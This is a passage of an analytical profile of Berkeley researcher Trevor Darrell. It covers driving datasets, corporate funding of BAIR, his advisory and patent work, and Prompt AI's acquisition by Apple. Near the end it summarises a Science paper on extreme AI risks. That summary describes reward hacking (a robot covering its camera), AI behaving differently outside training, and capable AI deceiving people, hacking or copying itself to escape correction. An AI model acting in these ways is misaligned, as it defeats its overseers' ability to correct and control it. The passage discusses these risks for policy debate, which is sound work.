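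| A label for every pixel, from 40 classes | 10,000 frames |
| Objects followed from frame to frame with boxes | 2,000 clips, about 400,000 frames |
| Objects followed from frame to frame with exact outlines | 90 clips |

The drivable-area labels distinguish the lane the driver is using from lanes the driver could move into. Both kinds of lane look like the same grey road, so a program has to use lane markings, other cars and the direction of traffic to tell them apart.

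Earlier driving datasets covered fewer places and conditions. Cityscapes, for example, came from German cities, and a program trained on it made mistakes even on the sky and traffic signs in the American video. This was the domain adaptation problem that Saenko and Darrell had studied using images from webcams and online shops.

Yu and colleagues also measured the problem within their own data. They trained the same object detector on different sets of 30,000 images and scored it by average precision. When trained on daytime images, it scored 30.6 in daylight and 23.6 at other times. When trained on images from those other times, it scored 25.9 in daylight and 25.3 at other times. A random mixture scored 29.5 in daylight and 26.0 at other times. With the number of images held constant, variety therefore lowered the daylight score only slightly and gave the best result in the harder conditions.

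Yu and colleagues reported that a dataset from Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, had fewer tracking clips than BDD100K but more than twice as many boxes. Darrell later conceded that BDD100K might no longer be the largest dataset overall. He thought it was still useful because companies often keep their driving data private, and university researchers need data they can all use.

### BAIR Commons

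DeepDrive had pooled company money for one field, and in 2019 BAIR announced the Open Research Commons, usually called BAIR Commons, to cover AI more generally. The first sponsors were Facebook, Amazon, Google, Samsung and the chip company Wave Computing. Fierce Electronics' *Partners Accelerate Deep Artificial Intelligence Research* reported that Wave was joining an advisory board for the programme. By November 2020 BAIR had added Microsoft and Alibaba to its list of participants and no longer listed Wave.

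The companies pay membership fees, and their researchers work directly with Berkeley students. All work done on campus is non-exclusive under BAIR's rules, so no sponsor can keep the results to itself. BAIR expects researchers to publish their findings and release their code. Berkeley and the company share the intellectual property from joint projects equally.

Malik, then both a Berkeley professor and a research director at Facebook, described each project as a triangle of a Berkeley student, a faculty member and a company researcher. Facebook planned up to eight such projects a year for five years, in fields including robotics, computer vision and computational linguistics. Across all its sponsors, BAIR started with funding for more than twenty projects. It also planned "lablets", shared spaces in its new offices where company researchers could work alongside students.

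BAIR and Facebook AI described the choice of projects differently. BAIR said that students would lead the design and that their home departments would have to approve the research before it began. Facebook AI said that a committee of its scientists would identify projects that could advance students' research and have real-world impact. Both accounts could be true if students propose projects and Facebook decides which to join. Facebook would then have more influence than DeepDrive's sponsors had in 2016, when Berkeley chose the projects.

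Malik's two jobs also make it harder to separate the university from its sponsor. Facebook AI said that professors with posts at both had "greatly aided" the partnership. Such people know which problems matter on each side and can bring the right researchers together, but they also have an interest in both sides of the deal.

### Does company money steer the research?

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) argues that large technology companies fund universities in ways that resemble the tobacco industry's earlier efforts to influence science. According to the paper, funding can make a company look socially responsible, affect what universities decide, change the questions that individual scientists ask, and help companies find already receptive academics. The comparison explains how sponsors could influence research, but it isn't evidence that they distorted any particular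 project at Berkeley.

The openness terms address part of this concern well. A DeepDrive sponsor could not delay an unwelcome paper, and a Commons sponsor cannot claim exclusive rights to a result. Outsiders can also check published code and data, as they can with BDD100K.

These protections do much less to limit sponsors' influence over what gets studied. DeepDrive's sponsors commented on proposals before Berkeley chose among them, and a student who wants a Facebook partner has a reason to propose something Facebook will like. If nobody funds research that could produce findings a company dislikes, the company has nothing to suppress, and open publication won't reveal the gap because there are no papers to publish.

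Darrell argues that working with companies makes the research better. He told SuperAnnotate that it is hard to do the best work alone in a university, and often hard in industry too. Companies have computing power and other resources, while universities have a wide range of ideas and energetic young researchers. Company funding pays for graphics processors and office space, but he considered the collaboration itself more valuable.

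This is plausible, especially for research that needs more computing than a university can afford. But good research can still favour a sponsor's interests, so the argument doesn't answer Abdalla and Abdalla's point about how research questions are chosen. Darrell also pointed out in the same interview that important advances sometimes come from two or three people with about $10,000 of equipment, and gave Krizhevsky's 2012 network as an example. So company partnerships may help, but not every important result depends on them.

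Citation data offer some support to both sides. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), a study from the University of Göttingen, found that 12 per cent of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of unfunded papers. The difference could arise because collaboration improves research or because companies fund researchers who are already successful. The study also found that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another and cite fewer unfunded papers. This fits the worry about a narrowing field, though papers on expensive, fast-moving subjects might cite one another regardless of who funded them.

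A better test would compare researchers before and after they joined DeepDrive or BAIR Commons, and with similar researchers who did not join. If Darrell is right, the sponsored researchers' work should improve by measures other than citations, such as how often other groups can reproduce it. If sponsors are steering the research, its topics should also move towards the sponsors' products.

DeepDrive's old proposals would be even more revealing. A researcher could compare drafts from before and after the companies commented, and accepted projects with rejected ones, to see whether sponsors changed the questions before the research began.

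## What has he done with companies, and what has he said about AI risk?

Darrell has raised company money for Berkeley and has also worked for many companies. His 2025 Embedded Vision Summit biography lists 15 that he has advised, as well as Prompt AI, a start-up he co-founded. He has also been chief scientist of the dashcam company Nexar and has given technical evidence in patent disputes.

### Advisory roles

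Most of the companies he advised were small and worked on computer vision. Larger companies bought at least six of them.

| Company | Business | Outcome, or his role in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tyzx | Stereo cameras that measure depth | Intel bought it |
| IQ Engines | Image recognition | Yahoo bought it |
| BotSquare/Flutter | Controlling a computer with hand gestures | Google bought it |
| MetaMind | Deep learning for images and text | Salesforce bought it |
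| DeepScale | Small, fast vision networks for cars | Tesla bought it in 2019 |
| WaveOne | Video compression using neural networks | Apple bought it in 2023 |
| Pinterest | Saving and searching for images | Grew into a large public company |
| Grabango | Shopping without a checkout | Closed in October 2024 |
| Nexar | Dashcams and driving data | Darrell was an adviser |
| SafelyYou | Detecting falls in care homes | Darrell was an adviser |
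| SuperAnnotate | Labelling and managing training data | Darrell was an adviser |

By 2025 he had stopped advising the other four, Koozoo, Trendage, Center Stage and KiwiBot. Some of the work was close to his own research. Tyzx employed Gaile Gordon and John Woodfill, who had developed the stereo head tracker with him at Interval, and Flutter worked on gestures, the subject of his early papers. Promising start-ups find it easier to attract well-known advisers, so the sales don't show that his advice made the companies succeed.

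He once had a much larger role at Nexar, which hired him as chief scientist in about 2017 to lead its research on machine vision and on predicting the paths of vehicles. He continued to work at Berkeley. AI Online's *Nexar Hires Professor Trevor Darrell as Chief Scientist* describes an app that turned a smartphone into a dashcam and warned drivers of hazards such as sudden braking ahead. Its users had driven more than 20 million miles, and the company had recorded over half a million dangerous events.

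Darrell said that before Nexar there had been no way to study a large set of driving data from varied environments. Nexar had joined Berkeley DeepDrive the year before and promised to share its data, which later went into BDD100K. Darrell was therefore leading research at a company that belonged to the university programme he also led. The announcement didn't disclose his pay or whether he held shares, so the size of his financial interest is hard to judge.

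Darrell was a consultant for Grabango, which aimed to let shoppers take their goods and leave without queuing. Cameras had to track people and products closely enough to work out who had taken what. Darrell told SuperAnnotate that a shop was in one way easier for computer vision than a disaster area, because the cameras stay put and the lighting hardly changes from day to day. A program can learn one place very well and doesn't have to handle a completely unfamiliar one.

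He thought cheaper sensors and easier installation would give Grabango an advantage over its competitors. He expected the technology to become widespread, though he declined to say when. Grabango closed in October 2024 after failing to raise enough money. Shops have to weigh the cost of such a system against ordinary tills and self-checkout, which already work, so the closure doesn't show that the vision system failed.

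Darrell's comments on Grabango come from a friendly interview with Tigran Petrosyan, the chief executive of SuperAnnotate. Darrell's 2025 biography lists him as an adviser to that company. Petrosyan said that SuperAnnotate had taken part in SkyDeck, Berkeley's start-up accelerator, and that meeting the university's vision researchers had helped the company a lot early on. The interview is good evidence of what Darrell thinks, but Petrosyan had little reason to press him on the weaknesses of the companies he advised.

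### Patent cases

Darrell also gave expert evidence for Samsung in *Apple v. Samsung*, the American lawsuit over smartphones and tablets. Samsung filed a declaration by him, with five exhibits, on 8 June 2012, according to Justia's *Apple Inc. v. Samsung Electronics Co. Ltd. et al* (2012).

The declaration supported Samsung's motion to strike expert testimony "based on undisclosed facts and theories". In an American patent case, each side has to disclose its theories before trial so that the other can prepare a reply. In ruling on such a motion, the court considers whether an expert went beyond what that side disclosed. It doesn't decide whether anyone infringed a patent, although losing a witness's theory can make infringement or invalidity much harder to prove. The court record entry doesn't identify the patent that Darrell addressed. One exhibit was a CV dated 24 February 2012, so his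 involvement may have begun some months before the June filing.

The following year Sony used his CV in two challenges to the validity of patents on panoramic images, US 6,665,003 and US 7,477,284. The patents belonged to Yissum, the technology-transfer company of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Sony brought the challenges through inter partes review, in which a company asks the US Patent Office to cancel a patent because earlier patents or publications had already disclosed the invention or made it obvious.

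Darrell's CV has a Sony exhibit number and the numbers of both cases on it. Companies usually file a CV to show that an expert they rely on is qualified, so Sony very probably hired him to assess the earlier work. The CV doesn't include his conclusions.

In both disputes he appeared on the side of a large electronics company. Expert witnesses are normally paid by the side that calls them but are supposed to give their own technical opinion, so this work is little evidence of his general view of patents or of either company.

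### Prompt AI

Darrell founded Prompt AI in San Francisco in 2023 with Tete Xiao, who has a computer science PhD from Berkeley. Xiao was chief executive and Darrell was president. Verdict, citing CNBC, reported that the company raised $5 million in its seed round, its first major investment. AIX and Abstract Ventures led the round.

Prompt AI described itself as an "ambient AI" company, meaning that its products would sense what was happening around them without waiting for a command. Darrell had similarly argued at MIT that devices should be perceptive. The company's website listed ten people, most of them engineers, including Seth Park as chief technology officer.

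Its main product, Seemour, was an app that connected to home security cameras. An ordinary camera may send the same alert for a burglar and the family dog. Seemour could recognise particular people, pets and objects, describe in words what they were doing, and warn the owner about anything unusual. Users could also ask it what had happened in front of the camera. The app combined recognition, which Darrell had studied for decades, with the newer ability of AI models to discuss images in ordinary language.

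At a meeting on 9 October 2025, Prompt AI's leaders told staff that Apple was about to hire some of them and acquire the company's technology. CNBC reported the plan after reviewing a recording of the meeting. According to AppleInsider, Prompt AI then had 11 people, and Xiao told them that the app and its technology worked well but the business model did not. Elon Musk's companies xAI and Neuralink had also approached Prompt AI about a deal.

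The terms were poor for some investors and employees. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly acquiring computer vision startup Prompt AI’s team and technology* quotes CNBC's report that investors would get some money but "won't be made whole". Employees who did not move to Apple would receive a reduced salary. Prompt AI's leaders also asked staff not to mention Apple while they looked for other jobs.

If the seed round was all the outside money Prompt AI raised, its investors recovered less than $5 million in total. Apple's full cost may have been higher, because in an "acquihire", where the buyer mainly wants the staff, much of the money can go to employees as pay. According to 9to5Mac, large technology companies have often used such deals to get AI researchers, partly to avoid scrutiny from competition regulators. Prompt AI's deal was far smaller than Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection AI, which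 cost about $650 million.

The deal did go through. European Union law requires Apple to report certain acquisitions, and Prompt AI appeared on the EU's public list in May 2026. MacRumors' *Apple Bought Color Grading Tool Color.io in January* (2026) places the purchase at around the same time as Apple's purchase of Color.io. heise online's *Apple buys German color grading tool Color.io* reports that Apple got employees and technology, that Seemour has closed, and that users' data will be deleted.

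The long gap between CNBC's report and the EU listing was normal. The EU waits at least four months after a company notifies it before publishing an entry, according to 9to5Mac's *Kuzu database company joins Apple’s list of recent acquisitions*. Apple must therefore have notified the EU by about mid-January 2026.

None of these reports says that Darrell joined Apple. Before the deal closed, AppleInsider noted that neither he nor Xiao was guaranteed to go. In June 2026 BAIR named him as the adviser of Grace Luo, a graduating PhD student who works on interpreting and controlling generative models, so he still had a role at Berkeley after the deal. He could also have taken a part-time post at Apple, since Berkeley professors can work for companies, as Malik did at Facebook.

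### The *Science* paper on extreme risks

Darrell's main public statement on the dangers of AI is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper he wrote with 24 other people and published in *Science* in May 2024. Its first two authors are Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, pioneers of deep learning. The others include Darrell's fellow Berkeley professors Pieter Abbeel, Dawn Song, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan.

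The paper starts with the speed of AI progress. Companies were rapidly increasing their spending on AI, and Bengio and colleagues saw no fundamental reason for its abilities to stop at the human level. A program can also work faster than a person and run as millions of copies. The group concluded that governments should take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people in many critical fields within this decade or the next.

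Companies were also trying to build systems that pursue goals on their own. Developers train such a system to score well on some measure of success, but the measure rarely captures everything they want. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera sees no mess might learn to cover the camera. A system may also behave well in training but badly in situations its training did not include. A developer could therefore give an AI a harmful goal without meaning to.

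With a weak system, people can notice the fault and correct it. Bengio and colleagues feared that a much more capable one might prevent this by deceiving people, hacking computers or copying itself to other machines. People might also hand over control willingly, because companies and armies that let AI make decisions could outcompete those that didn't. Bengio and colleagues warned that, in the worst case, humanity could lose control permanently and even die out.

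The argument depends heavily on whether an AI with the wrong goal could escape correction. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that computer worms already spread despite efforts to stop them. But a worm is small and can run almost anywhere, while the most capable AI systems need a lot of computing power, which makes an escaped copy easier to find. The comparison becomes stronger if capable systems come to need less computing power, or if an AI can persuade people to give it the computers it needs.

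In their best-known proposal, they called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety, so the change would be large. It would also be hard to enforce without an agreed definition of safety research, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can count as both safety research and product development.

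They also wanted governments to have expert institutions that could act quickly. Developers would report incidents, protect whistleblowers and give outside auditors enough access to test their systems. Developers of the most powerful systems would bear the burden of showing that their plans kept the risks within acceptable limits. Governments would be ready to license development, restrict how much an AI may do on its own, and halt work if a system showed worrying abilities. Some of these rules would take effect automatically when AI reached a specified level of ability and would relax if progress slowed.

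Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) criticise this general approach in *AI as Normal Technology*, though the essay is not a direct reply to the *Science* paper. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They also argue that an AI's abilities don't automatically give it power, since people can limit what it can access. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few licensed developers, which they think would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They would rather strengthen society's defences against accidents and misuse.

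Bengio and colleagues had already answered part of this by arguing that governments have to prepare before the largest risks appear, and they noted that the world took decades to confront climate change. Rules that depend on what AI can do also partly meet the objection about timing, because they are less strict if progress is slow. But they don't settle the dispute about licensing. Limiting who may build an AI system makes sense if a single badly controlled one could cause a catastrophe, but it could also give more power to a few companies, which may be the greater danger.

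Darrell probably accepted the paper's main argument and recommendations, since *Science* requires every author to approve the text. The paper doesn't show which parts he wrote. Because 25 people had to accept the wording, it also doesn't show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is or whether he would have recommended the same policies on his own. It is unclear whether he took a public position on SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, or on the 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

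### His other remarks on AI

When speaking for himself, Darrell has mostly talked about what AI can do for people. In the SuperAnnotate interview, he looked forward to shops where nobody has to sit at a cash register. He hoped staff would make better use of their time by supervising the machines instead. He didn't discuss what would happen if a shop needed fewer supervisors than cashiers.

He also described work at Berkeley on synthetic aperture radar, which forms images from radio waves and so works through cloud and at night. Labelled radar images are scarce, so the researchers trained one model on both radar images and ordinary aerial photographs. They hid parts of the images and had the model reconstruct them, which let it learn from unlabelled images. The model could then help to tell whether a building had been destroyed or whether vehicles were on a road.

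Darrell mentioned wildfires and other disasters as uses, and said the war in Ukraine had also prompted interest at Berkeley. The same damage map could guide a rescue team or an army. The *Science* paper lists automated warfare among the dangers of AI, although interpreting an image is very different from letting a machine decide whom to attack.

He ended the interview by encouraging newcomers to the field. He said they could learn a lot from local mentors and the open-source community, even without a place at a leading laboratory, and that "even small teams can still have a big impact". He gave the recent example of a small group in Germany that had produced some of the best image-generation models.

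This optimism is in slight tension with the *Science* paper, which proposes rules mainly for the most powerful systems and the large companies that build them. If a few people can find a much cheaper way to build such a system, regulators who watch only the biggest companies could miss it. Both views can still be right, since a small team may invent a method that only a large company can afford to use at full scale.
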